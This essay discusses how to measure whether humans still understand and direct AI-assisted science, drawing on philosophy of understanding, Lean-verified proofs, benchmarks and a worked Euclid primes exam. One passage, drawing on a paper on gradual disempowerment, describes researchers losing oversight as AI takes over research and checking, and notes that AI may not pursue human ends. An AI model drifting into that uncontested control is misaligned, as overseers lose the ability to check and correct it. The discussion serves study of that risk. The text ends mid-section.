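# Measuring whether humans still understand and direct scientific research

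## What does it mean for humans to understand and direct research?

Someone who learns from a reliable teacher that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows, in a limited sense, why the sea rises and falls. But that knowledge alone isn't enough to explain why most coasts have two high tides a day when the moon passes overhead only once, or to predict what would happen if the moon were twice as far away. An oceanographer can do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts how the philosopher Duncan Pritchard used the tides to make this point. A curious person told only the cause will keep asking until she sees how it produces the effect.

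This gap now matters in practice for science because artificial intelligence (AI) systems prove theorems, predict the shapes of proteins and carry out whole research projects. Their results can be correct and useful even when nobody can explain them, and sometimes nobody chose to look for them. Finding out how common this is requires measuring how far people understand scientific results and how far they still decide what science investigates, neither of which can be observed directly.

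### Verified results and understood results

Understanding a result means being able to explain why it holds, say what would change if conditions changed, and find errors in it. Philosophers disagree about whether this takes a special mental power or just well-organised knowledge. The dispute matters less for measurement, because on either view people who understand can do things that others cannot. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen. The philosopher Alison Hills lists further signs, such as putting an explanation in your own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case.

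Mathematics gives the cleanest examples, since a proof can remove all doubt and still explain very little. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, compares two proofs of one old fact: if two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 4² + 7². One proof is a line of school algebra:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

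Anyone can multiply out both sides and see that they agree, but this doesn't show where the right-hand side came from. The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. The norm of such a number is (a + bi)(a − bi), which equals a² + b², so every sum of two squares is the norm of one of these numbers. The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, so multiplying two sums of two squares gives another sum of two squares. The right-hand side is the norm of (a + bi)(c + di). A reader who has followed this can also say what happens if the problem changes. Numbers of the form a² + 2b² behave the same way, because a square root of −2 can replace i.

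Both proofs establish the theorem equally well, so a test of correctness cannot distinguish them, and we need two terms. A verified result is one that has passed an accepted check of correctness, such as replication of an experiment. An understood result is a verified result that people in the field can also explain, defend and challenge. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) make this distinction in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, as part of a framework for deciding which research tasks to hand to AI. They add that verification does not quite establish truth. Replication shows that a finding is robust, and a formal check shows only that a statement, as written, follows.

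The formal check is usually done in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that authors writing for human readers skip the obvious steps, but Lean requires all of them. The hard part for people is therefore rewriting the argument in a form Lean accepts. Once that is done, a mathematician can rely on the theorem without having read the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that one of its internal models had produced, many with Lean versions. Heidari and Mohseni count such results as verified, but not as understood until mathematicians can explain them, criticise them and rebuild the arguments without the machine.

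In biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind trained it on shapes that laboratories had already measured, and each prediction comes with confidence scores for its parts. A biologist who looks up a predicted shape learns the protein's final form but not the physical process by which it folds.

Unease about such results is older than today's AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The computer checked far more cases than a person could, and mathematicians argued about the proof. William Thurston, whom Avigad quotes, thought the argument arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

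### Comprehension, capability and direction

Understanding has parts that can fail separately. One is comprehension, the ability to explain a result's claims, assumptions, methods and limits. Another is capability retention, a community's continuing ability to do and check its work without depending on a particular AI system. Few researchers work out by hand what their statistical software computes, though many can explain the method. A technician, on the other hand, can repeat a laboratory procedure correctly for years without knowing why one of its steps is there.

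Good output is not evidence that humans understand or direct the research. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, imagine a graduate student who has a language model draft the argument of a review article and then refines the phrasing. The article reads well and scores well, but she struggles to defend its central argument because she didn't do the reasoning herself. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why the timing of a test matters. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish performance while the tool is available from performance on later tasks without it, and a study that measures only the first will miss her problem.

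Humans direct research when accountable people decide which questions researchers pursue and what the findings mean. An AI system can rank thousands of candidate drugs faster than any team, but which disease deserves the funding is still a judgment about what people care about. Research can have human direction without human understanding, or the reverse. A health ministry could choose a question carefully and receive an answer that no one can explain. People could also master and teach the answer to a question that an AI system picked.

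Direction is also hard to observe. If a researcher approves the hypothesis at the top of an AI system's list, an observer can't tell whether she chose it or merely agreed to it. Heidari and Mohseni therefore look for evidence that others can check: a named person who answers for the question, can give reasons for pursuing it, and has real authority to reject the AI's proposal. This approach seems right, although a person can have that authority for years without using it.

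### One person, a group, a whole field

The examples so far have mostly been about individuals, but the three properties also apply to laboratories and whole fields, and a group may not have the same properties as its individual members. Direction is the clearest example. Every scientist in a field might freely choose her own problem, and the field might still drift towards a few topics because everyone had asked the same system for suggestions.

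The claim is more controversial for understanding. Some philosophers hold that talk of a group understanding something is only a figure of speech, and others hold that a group understands something when most of its members do. In *Group Understanding*, Boyd (2019) defends the stronger view that a group can understand something that no single member does. One of his starting points is the case of the USS Palau, whose crew anchored the ship safely after a serious malfunction. According to Edwin Hutchins, who studied the case, nobody on the bridge could have done this alone.

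Boyd then uses two imaginary garages to show what such a group needs besides clever members. Both employ equally good specialists in brakes, engines and wheel alignment. In one, the specialists trust one another and share what they find, while in the other they work in isolation and redo each other's jobs. A car comes in with an odd noise caused by the brakes and the alignment together. Either garage may get rid of the noise, but only the specialists who talk to each other can tell the owner why it happened. For Boyd, a group grasps something when its members each hold some of the pieces and knowingly rely on one another to put them together.

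A sceptic could object that the garage only produces understanding, which some individual must then have. Boyd replies that no mechanic can explain the whole repair, so if anyone understands it, the group does. Whether or not a group can literally understand something, the example gives a practical rule for research with AI: people must hold all the pieces. If one piece exists only inside an AI system that cannot explain it to anyone, the people have a gap in their understanding, however well they work together.

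Pure mathematics has a case on a much larger scale. In algebra, a group is a collection of operations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, in which doing two operations in a row, or reversing one, always gives an operation in the collection. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as prime numbers are of whole numbers, and the classification theorem lists them all. According to *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, 2023), more than a hundred mathematicians contributed to its proof, mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s. Estimates of the proof's length range from 5,000 to 15,000 pages. No individual has read all of it, and one commentator on a 260-page instalment admitted in print that he had not followed every detail.

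In its best years, the field probably understood the proof to a large extent. The specialists met often, exchanged drafts and knew who could do what. But they also trusted work they had not checked. Daniel Gorenstein, the nearest thing the project had to a manager, declared the proof complete as of February 1981, and the field considered it finished. One serious gap remained until 2004, when two mathematicians closed it with a monograph of about 1,000 pages.

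The classification also shows how mathematicians can lose the ability to reconstruct a proof while the theorem remains accepted. Much of the know-how was never written down, and the people who had it were growing old. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," one of them, Stephen Smith, said in 2015. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a complete Lean version of the proof. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code. The worry that the 15,000 pages contain an error has largely gone, but Smith's worry remains because checking the proof by computer does not teach a young mathematician how to rebuild the argument.

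### Indicators and how they mislead

An indicator is something observable that people use to estimate a property they cannot observe directly. For example, a doctor takes a patient's temperature to judge whether they have an infection, although a fever can have other causes and some infections don't cause one. Similarly, an examiner can ask a researcher an unexpected question about a result and infer from the answer, with some risk of error, what the researcher understands.

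Asking people whether they understand is the easiest test, but a poor one. Psychologists such as Frank Keil have found that people routinely overrate their grasp of how things work. Many believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but make serious mistakes when they try to explain it. The philosopher Henk de Regt has argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a turning point for the subject. Fluent AI-written explanations probably make the problem worse, because readers can easily mistake following a smooth text for understanding its argument.

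The other easy option is scientometrics, the statistical study of science through papers, citations, authors and topics. Its great strength is scale, since researchers can follow millions of publications over decades and see which subjects grow and which shrink. But it records only the traces that research leaves behind. A citation shows that an author mentioned a paper, and long before AI, scientists were citing papers they had not read. Heidari and Mohseni argue that the number of papers loses its value as a sign of contribution once AI makes correct papers with polished prose easy to produce.

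Even with good tests of individuals, a field's understanding can't be measured by simply adding up the scores. Suppose a result holds for two reasons together, and three specialists sit an exam on it. One knows only the first reason, another only the second, and the third knows both and how they combine. Two of the three know each reason, so counting reason by reason makes it seem that a majority has the whole explanation, when only one person can give it. Boyd uses a puzzle of this form to argue against the idea that a group's understanding is a sum over its members. Survey designers face the same problem and have to decide beforehand whether to report how many people know each reason or how many can give the whole explanation.

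The last difficulty is that an indicator can become less reliable once people have a stake in the result. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities start using them for control. Goodhart's law, as it is usually stated, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An oral exam reveals understanding as long as learning the subject is the easiest way to prepare. If careers depend on the exam and the questions become predictable, candidates can memorise answers that an AI system wrote, and the pass rate will rise even though nobody understands more. If the examiner thinks up new questions each time, the exam is much harder to prepare for, but it also costs far more than counting papers.

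## If a result is correct, does it matter whether any human understands it?

Paying an examiner to write new questions for each test is worthwhile only if it matters that people understand results whose correctness nobody doubts. Those who think it doesn't matter would rather spend the money on measuring how often AI systems make mistakes. The two sides would also disagree about how bad a score has to be before anyone should worry. If half the correct results in a field have no human explanation, those who value understanding would say the field is failing at part of its job, while the others would say it has twice as many results as it would otherwise have.

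### Understanding as an aim of science

Heidari and Mohseni defend human understanding while assuming that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so they can't simply point to its mistakes. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly, with a vaccine for a new virus or a proof of an old conjecture, but gives no explanations. They think people should use its answers, but nobody in that world could explain why the vaccine works or continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

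In their view, one essential aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding of the world", in the service of human ends and values. By "collective" they mean that nobody has to understand everything, as long as people together understand all of it. By "durable" they mean that each generation of researchers passes on its ability to understand to the next, which an archive of correct results cannot do. Human ends matter because the facts don't determine which questions are worth asking. The public and its institutions should set the goals and uses of research, while researchers judge hypotheses, methods and interpretations. These roles overlap, for example in deciding how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have serious consequences.

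They divide understanding into three dimensions: comprehension, capability retention and critical assessment, which is the ability to challenge a claim and reject it when necessary. They expect that people will often still be able to comprehend AI results, but that heavy reliance on AI will erode the other two more easily. If so, scientists in a field could do well on a survey that only asked them to explain AI results, even if they had lost the ability to find mistakes in those results.

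They derive a two-part test from this aim for handing a research task to AI. First, the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must still direct the research. In a systematic review of a well-organised literature, AI can find and screen the papers, because most of the understanding comes from synthesising them. In ethnography, the relationship between the researcher and the people she studies is the method, so replacing her with AI changes the research itself.

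For their own paper, for example, Heidari worked out the thesis and the recommendations herself, and Anthropic's AI model Claude suggested the wording of the definition and the test. The test permits this as long as the two authors can defend the wording on their own.

### Three reasons, and a slow loss of control

The first reason Heidari and Mohseni give for science to aim at understanding is that it is an achievement worth having for its own sake. Many scientists would agree. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine a very similar oracle, one that predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment, and write that scientists would not be satisfied with it. That is probably true, but a taxpayer could still ask why she should pay to satisfy them.

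Their instrumental reason is more likely to persuade her. People who understand a subject can anticipate, diagnose and correct failures, including those of the AI systems they use. This may seem to reintroduce AI mistakes after assuming them away. The authors reply that a system that is more accurate than people today may not stay accurate in new areas, and may not pursue human ends.

Human checkers can help even if they are worse at science than the AI system they check. Suppose the system gets 10 results in 1,000 wrong and human reviewers notice only three of the errors. Seven errors then remain, although the reviewers' false alarms offset some of the benefit. A second AI system might notice nine, or none at all if it learned from the same data and makes the same mistakes. Human reviewers have the advantage of independence, and the authors want a check that doesn't rely wholly on the systems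 under examination. They accept that this independence would matter less if people could verify that AI systems shared human aims.

The remaining reason, collective self-determination, would be no weaker. A society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest what they don't understand. Here the authors draw on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Applied to science, the argument is that researchers gradually hand over tasks because AI does them better, and their own skills fade. Later they hand over the checking and criticism as well. Each step may be sensible, and nobody decides to give up control, but in the end the community can no longer examine or contest the knowledge it depends on. The mechanism is plausible, but only measurements of people's skills over time can show how far it has gone.

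Evans and Duede think in *After science* that part of this change has begun. They write that human control over nature is starting to outpace human understanding of it, and that control sometimes seems possible with no understanding at all. In the past, curiosity led people to seek understanding, and control often followed. Evans and Duede worry that if control comes without understanding, scientists may lose some of the curiosity that leads them to new questions. That should trouble even someone who only cares about control. But the effect could also go the other way, since a correct answer that nobody can explain is something to be curious about.

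### Science already runs on trust

One objection is that scientists have always relied on things they could not check. Hardwig (1985) made this point in *Epistemic Dependence* with a particle physics paper that had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. One author told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment, and that none of the 99 could have made the changes to physical theory that the results might require. Hardwig added that many authors of such a paper will not even know how the team arrived at a given number in it.

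Hardwig concluded that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim just by having good reasons to think that someone else has the evidence. Either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence themselves, or knowledge sometimes belongs to the community as a whole. If a physicist can rely on an analysis she could not have done, it seems odd to forbid her from relying on an AI system with a better record than her colleagues.

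Heidari and Mohseni reply that when the physicist relies on a colleague, the understanding still exists in someone whom others can question and hold to account. Hardwig partly supports them, because he says that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence, and in 1985 that could only be a person. The reply succeeds as a claim about understanding, because the 99 physicists could in principle have assembled the whole explanation from what each of them knew. It is weaker as a claim about whether the physicist may believe the result, because a machine can also have good evidence, and a complete Lean proof is evidence whether a person or a machine wrote it.

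Philosophers have debated a narrower version of this question about AlphaFold. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the common view that scientists who depend on each other's work need trust, and can only trust agents who answer for their actions. If nobody understands what a neural network has learned, there is no such agent to trust for that part of the work. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that scientists can rely on AI without this kind of trust in it, provided that convincing tests show the system is reliable for the use in question and trustworthy researchers carried them out properly. A biologist using AlphaFold, for example, can trust the people who compared its predictions with measured structures.

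This seems right for a biologist who uses a predicted shape in the kind of case that those people tested, but it is hard to know when a new case is of that kind. *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (2025) uses the philosopher Eamon Duede's phrase "brute inductivism" for trusting a system on its track record alone, and warns that past success guarantees nothing in new settings. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes how this can go wrong. A network may sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer very accurately by using non-medical information left in them by mistake. More tests on images from the same hospital would add to its excellent record without revealing the problem.

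Scientists also often use a prediction without testing it first. According to Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, they take most AlphaFold predictions at face value in further modelling, for example in drug discovery, and do the experiments much later. Until then, they rely on AlphaFold's good average record instead of a check on the particular protein.

Ortmann's case also concerns a system whose workings are opaque but whose output is easy to read. A biologist can inspect a predicted shape and compare it with a measured one. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* separates this from cases where people can't understand the output itself, such as AI-designed computer chips that are too complex for human engineers to understand. Engineers can still test how such a chip behaves, but they can't tell from the design where it is likely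 to fail.

Heidari and Mohseni answer that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that science also aims at understanding. That will persuade only people who already accept this aim. A better reply is that Ortmann's own position requires people who can choose the tests, notice when a new use differs from the old ones and recognise a failure. They don't need to know why a protein folds as it does, but they do need to know a good deal of biology. So even if reliability is enough, a field still needs some experts.

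### Could an AI system discover things, or choose for us?

Some philosophers deny that AI systems can make scientific discoveries, because the systems lack competence in the field, awareness of their own limits or general knowledge of the subject. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, answer with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed bursts at regular intervals on the chart recorder of a new radio telescope. She called them "scruff" and couldn't explain why they mattered. Antony Hewish and others worked out that the source was a new kind of object, a pulsar, but it would be absurd to say that Bell Burnell did not discover it.

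For Duede and Friedman, a discovery either reveals a gap in what scientists know, as the pulsar did, or bridges one, as a solution to a well-defined problem does. AI systems can do both, though Duede and Friedman add that this does not make an AI system a scientist or a candidate for prizes.

They seem to be right about credit, but this barely weakens the case for understanding. Bell Burnell's bursts became part of astrophysics because people went on to explain them. If nobody had, she would still have found something, but astronomers would have been left with a strange line on a chart. One can credit an AI system with a discovery and still think that most of the scientific work remains. Duede co-wrote both this defence of AI discovery and the warning in *After science*, and the two are consistent.

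A bolder proposal is to count AI systems as members of the scientific community, so that the community understands whatever they understand. Heidari and Mohseni answer that this still wouldn't be human understanding, which is true, but almost by definition. Their more useful point is that an AI system currently isn't accountable, because it has no reputation at stake in its claims and colleagues can't sanction it as they would a careless scientist. They accept that this could change, since communities have changed their membership rules before. Their case would then rest on the intrinsic value of understanding, on self-determination, and on the need for human checks for as long as nobody can independently confirm the systems' reliability and aims.

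An AI system that knew human values perfectly might also choose research questions better than today's funders, who rarely consult the people affected. Heidari and Mohseni reply that even if an AI system could predict an election winner with certainty, announcing the name would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. They welcome AI that collects public preferences and proposes research agendas, and they would let people delegate routine choices. The election comparison works well for large public priorities but less well where a small committee now decides behind closed doors, because there is no public deliberation for the AI to bypass. They say this is a reason to include more people. That is fair, but it means that human approval of a research agenda is weak evidence of the public direction they have in mind.

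### The price of waiting

If AI could cure a disease years sooner, waiting until scientists understood every step would let people die. Doctors have never required that much understanding before using a treatment. They used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one.

Heidari and Mohseni agree about the drugs. Their framework lets doctors use a treatment that has passed clinical trials, as long as the scientific record labels it as not yet understood and work on explaining it continues. In emergencies the research itself may skip the work of understanding, under four conditions:

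- The stakes are exceptional.
- The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, decide on it democratically.
- The researchers disclose it.
- The results get priority for explanation later.

People keep control of the research questions throughout. The democratic condition could be hard to meet in a fast-moving epidemic, because a proper public decision might take longer than the research.

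This deals with anaesthesia and lithium, but the authors admit that explaining a treatment that already works uses money that could go towards finding another. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the explanations lead to, and Krenn and Champion give an encouraging example. Krenn's group uses AI to design physics experiments that no human had managed to find, and working out why a design succeeds has usually taken weeks. In 2021 the group introduced Theseus, an algorithm that represents its designs as simplified graphs that people can usually understand at once. One design produced entanglement, a quantum link between particles, in simple two-state systems. Seeing why it worked allowed the researchers to extend the idea to more complicated systems. However, this is one group's account of its own field, and many AI results will take much longer than a few weeks to explain.

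Another objection is that wanting humans to understand results is just nostalgia. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, yet science has continued. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when individuals gave up a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers or specialists. Even in the four-colour proof, which relied on a computer, people designed the strategy and understood the program. AI can take over a task and leave no one who understands it, and it can also take over the checking.

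The reply is mostly convincing, but it has important exceptions. The know-how behind the classification of finite simple groups was disappearing as the mathematicians who proved it aged, and AI had nothing to do with that. Because fields were losing understanding before AI, a low score today is weak evidence of AI's effect unless there is a score from before AI to compare it with.

### Is an unintelligible proof a proof?

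Mathematics offers the strongest support for the view that reliability is enough, because a proof checker leaves so little room for error. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisations behind Lean and its main library expressed full confidence that the proof is correct, although people can barely read it.

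De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof in the full sense has to be intelligible, and that mathematicians must be able to share it. They say proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a mathematician can check every step herself. If she can't follow the argument, she has to trust another person or a machine.

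As an argument about what justifies belief, this is not very strong. The authors themselves say that ordinary proofs contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often have to trust each other outside their own areas. A Lean proof leaves no steps out, and other people can rerun the check, so it seems to be at least as good a reason to believe a theorem as an ordinary proof. If Lean verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the hypothesis would be settled whatever we called the file.

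For most of history, proving a new theorem meant grasping the ideas that make it true, and other mathematicians could then use those ideas elsewhere. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem of his own that was straightforward to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He says that research isn't always like this. But when it is, a proof that yields no usable ideas leaves out much of what mathematicians were hoping for.

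### What each side would measure

Someone who thinks reliability is enough should measure how often AI systems are wrong in the ways scientists actually use them, particularly in unfamiliar cases, and whether competent people ran the tests. Ratti's concept of "epistemic control" offers a way to make this more precise. Scientists have epistemic control over a method to the extent that they can establish that it meets their field's standards and can trace how it reached its outcome. Biologists can do both at every step of the standard laboratory technique for copying DNA, but they may manage only some of this with a neural network. Because control comes in degrees, a field could track it over time. On this view, a field may be healthy even if hardly anyone can explain its results, provided that it keeps enough people who can test the systems.

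Heidari and Mohseni's principle requires broader measurements. These would cover whether people in a field can explain and challenge its results, whether they could do the work without the AI, whether new researchers are learning to do the same, and who is accountable for the choice of questions. De Toffoli and Duede's argument suggests a measurement more specific to mathematics, namely whether mathematicians can explain a proof to one another and use its ideas on other problems.

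How low a score is acceptable depends on why understanding matters. If it is valuable in itself, every unexplained result is a loss, including a harmless one about prime numbers. If it matters because it helps people catch failures, an unexplained drug that millions take is far more worrying than an unexplained theorem that nobody uses. If it matters for self-determination, results that bear on public decisions matter most. Heidari and Mohseni let each field decide how large a gap between verified and understood results it will accept. That's sensible, but two fields could then reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same score.

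A funder who can't decide between these views and can afford only one measurement should probably test whether people can find errors in AI results without the AI's help. Ortmann's view requires people who can tell when a system has failed, and Heidari and Mohseni's view requires people who can reject what a system produces.

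## How can understanding be tested?

Testing whether researchers can find errors without help means assuming that understanding shows in what people can do. Teachers assume the same when they set an exam, since they can't observe a student's understanding directly. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) develop this assumption into a theory that treats scientific understanding as an ability, and they propose to measure it with graded questions.

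### Understanding as something people can do

The theory builds on earlier work by Henk de Regt, who co-wrote the paper. In his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation that fits the observations, doesn't contradict itself and rests on a theory they find intelligible. One sign that they find a theory intelligible is that they can see what typically follows from it without exact calculation. For example, a physicist who knows the theory of gases can tell straight away that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside it.

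Barman and colleagues argue against treating understanding as a kind of knowledge. One of their reasons is that knowledge has to be true, while scientists gain understanding from simplified models and from theories that later turn out to be false. Newton's theory of gravity is slightly wrong, but someone who can use it understands the tides better than someone who has memorised a tide table.

Avigad takes a similar view of mathematics. He thinks understanding a proof includes being able to discover it, and others like it. He describes understanding a concept in the same way. A student who understands groups can give the definition, recognise a new example and apply the theorems, and she won't learn all this just by looking at more groups. But Avigad wants an account of the abilities behind correct answers, rather than reducing understanding to the answers themselves. Some of these abilities,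 such as seeing an analogy between two areas of mathematics, are hard to turn into exam questions.

Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, thinks that ability alone is not enough for understanding. Someone with sharp eyesight can see more than her neighbour without understanding more. A radiologist who can spot a tumour on an x-ray does understand something, because she learned to do it, does it deliberately and deserves credit for the effort. Stuart calls such abilities skills. For Stuart, a person has pragmatic understanding of a system when she has the skills to manipulate it successfully for her own goals, even as conditions vary, and is responsible for having acquired those skills.

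He criticises Barman and colleagues' test because an AI system might pass it with mere abilities. He also doubts that answers alone can show whether an AI system represents the phenomenon in question. These worries matter less with human candidates, since people have to learn to explain quantum mechanics. But if he is right that a skill is better developed the more it still works when conditions change, a test that covers only familiar cases will overrate people.

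### Recall, explanation and what-if questions

Barman and colleagues propose the Scientific Understanding Benchmark, which measures how well someone understands a phenomenon by testing three abilities, each with its own type of question.

The lowest level is having enough relevant information. Examiners test this with "what" questions, such as "What is the charge of the electron?" Candidates can answer from memory or by looking it up. A correct answer is necessary for understanding but far from sufficient, because candidates can give it without using the information.

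The next step is building an explanation. A "why" question can be about a single fact, such as why electric charge is conserved. It can also be about a contrast, such as why one patient recovered on a treatment when another didn't, or a common cause, such as why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate. Contrasts are especially useful to an examiner, who can change the comparison to ask about the same phenomenon in a way that a memorised answer doesn't fit.

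At the highest level, candidates answer questions about what would happen, or would have happened, under different conditions. Some questions change a quantity already in the model, such as the stiffness of a spring with a weight bouncing on it. Others introduce something outside the model, such as the spring breaking. To answer, candidates need a good explanation and have to know where it stops applying.

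An answer Isaac Newton gave in the 1690s shows why this level is needed. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) recount in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that someone asked him which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation was wrong and would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem. He would have received full marks on a recall question, and a hurried examiner might have accepted his explanation too.

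Barman and colleagues prefer to keep all the levels in the test, even though anyone who can answer what-if questions can presumably explain the phenomenon as well. They do so because many people can explain something without being able to reason about changed conditions, and a test made up only of what-if questions would give them the same result as people who know nothing. Keeping all the levels seems right for a field trying to find out where its understanding stops.

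The score is a weighted count of correct answers. Experts in each field would write the questions, vary their difficulty and format, test people more than once and keep the answers off the internet. The paper doesn't specify the weights and notes that experts may disagree about what score shows sufficient understanding.

Barman and colleagues present a benchmark design with sample questions and call for each field to write its own tests, but they did not run the benchmark on people or machines. Their paper therefore gives no evidence on whether a scientist would score similarly on two different sets of questions, or whether a high score predicts anything outside the exam. The design also has no separate level for finding errors, although people can often explain something well and still miss a flaw in someone else's explanation. An examiner who cares about catching AI mistakes would have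 to add such a level.

### An exam on Euclid's primes

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to show how all of these questions work. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1:

N = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + 1

Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so some prime divides N. But dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the prime that divides N is not on the list. Every finite list of primes therefore leaves at least one out.

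A recall question about Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes might ask which number the proof builds from the list 2, 3, 5. The answer is 31, and anyone who remembers to multiply the primes and add 1 can give it.

An explanation question might ask why Euclid adds 1, rather than 2, to the product of the listed primes. If the list is 2, 3, 5, adding 2 gives 32, whose only prime factor is 2, which is already on the list. Adding 1 prevents this because a prime that divided both the product and the sum would also have to divide 1. The examiner can then ask whether subtracting 1 would work. It would, unless the list contains only 2, because 2 − 1 = 1 has no prime factors.

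For the planted error, the examiner hands out a slightly altered proof: "Multiply the first few primes together and add 1. None of those primes divides the result, so the result is itself a new prime." This looks right after a few examples, because the first five results (3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311) are all prime. The sixth is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The original argument shows only that the result's prime factors are missing from the list of primes that were multiplied. A candidate who has followed that argument can see the gap without finding the sixth result, which a candidate relying on examples would need.

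In the transfer question, candidates use the idea on a new problem. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, so it has the form 4k + 1 or 4k + 3. Can Euclid's trick show that there are infinitely many primes of each form?

It works for 4k + 3 with one change. Given a list of primes of this form, let

N = 4 × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ − 1

This number, N, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Multiplying numbers of the form 4k + 1 always gives another number of that form, since (4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1. So the prime factors of N can't all have the form 4k + 1, and because N is odd, at least one must have the form 4k + 3. That prime is not on the list, because N is one less than a multiple of every prime there. For example, the list 3, 7, 11 gives 923, which is 13 × 71. The factor 13 has the form 4k + 1, but 71 = 4 × 17 + 3 is a new prime of the form 4k + 3.

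The simple argument fails for primes of the form 4k + 1 if the only change is to add 1 instead of subtracting it. A list containing only the prime 5 then gives 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which is 3 × 7, and both factors have the form 4k + 3. Two numbers of that form multiply to one of the form 4k + 1, so N need not have a prime factor of the kind we want. There are still infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1. One proof uses N = (2 × p₁ × … × pₙ)² + 1 and the fact that every odd prime factor of a number of the form x² + 1 has the form 4k + 1. A good candidate will say that the simple argument fails, without concluding that the theorem is false.

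This comes close to Avigad's ability to find other proofs like the one in front of you, but only if the problem is new to the candidate. The 4k + 3 proof is a standard textbook exercise that many mathematics students have seen. An examiner who suspects memorisation could ask about primes that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Applying the same method to a list containing only 19 gives 5 × 19 − 1 = 94, which is 2 × 47, and both factors leave a remainder of 2. Someone who understands why the method worked for 4k + 3 will notice that two remainders of 2 multiply to a remainder of 4, so the proof fails.

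### Can a machine's knowledge pass to people?

The examiner in the primes example knows the answers. With AI results, people may first have to learn the idea from a machine, and a test can then show whether they have learned it. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues proposed a test in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions both. Under their proposal, the teacher understands the theory if the referee can't distinguish the quality of the two's explanations.

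Barman and colleagues point out that a good teacher could fail because of a slow student, and that a teacher and student who are equally wrong would pass. They would instead test the student before and after the lesson, using different questions on the same material each time, and test the teacher separately.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with some of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, and became far stronger than any person. The researchers wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and test whether people could learn them.

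AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position and compared its numbers, z⁺, with the numbers z⁻ from a worse line that the program had considered. They then looked for a vector v, another list of numbers, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step of the two lines. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.) Many vectors can satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which tends to leave most entries at zero. Each such vector was a candidate concept. For ideas that consist in preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

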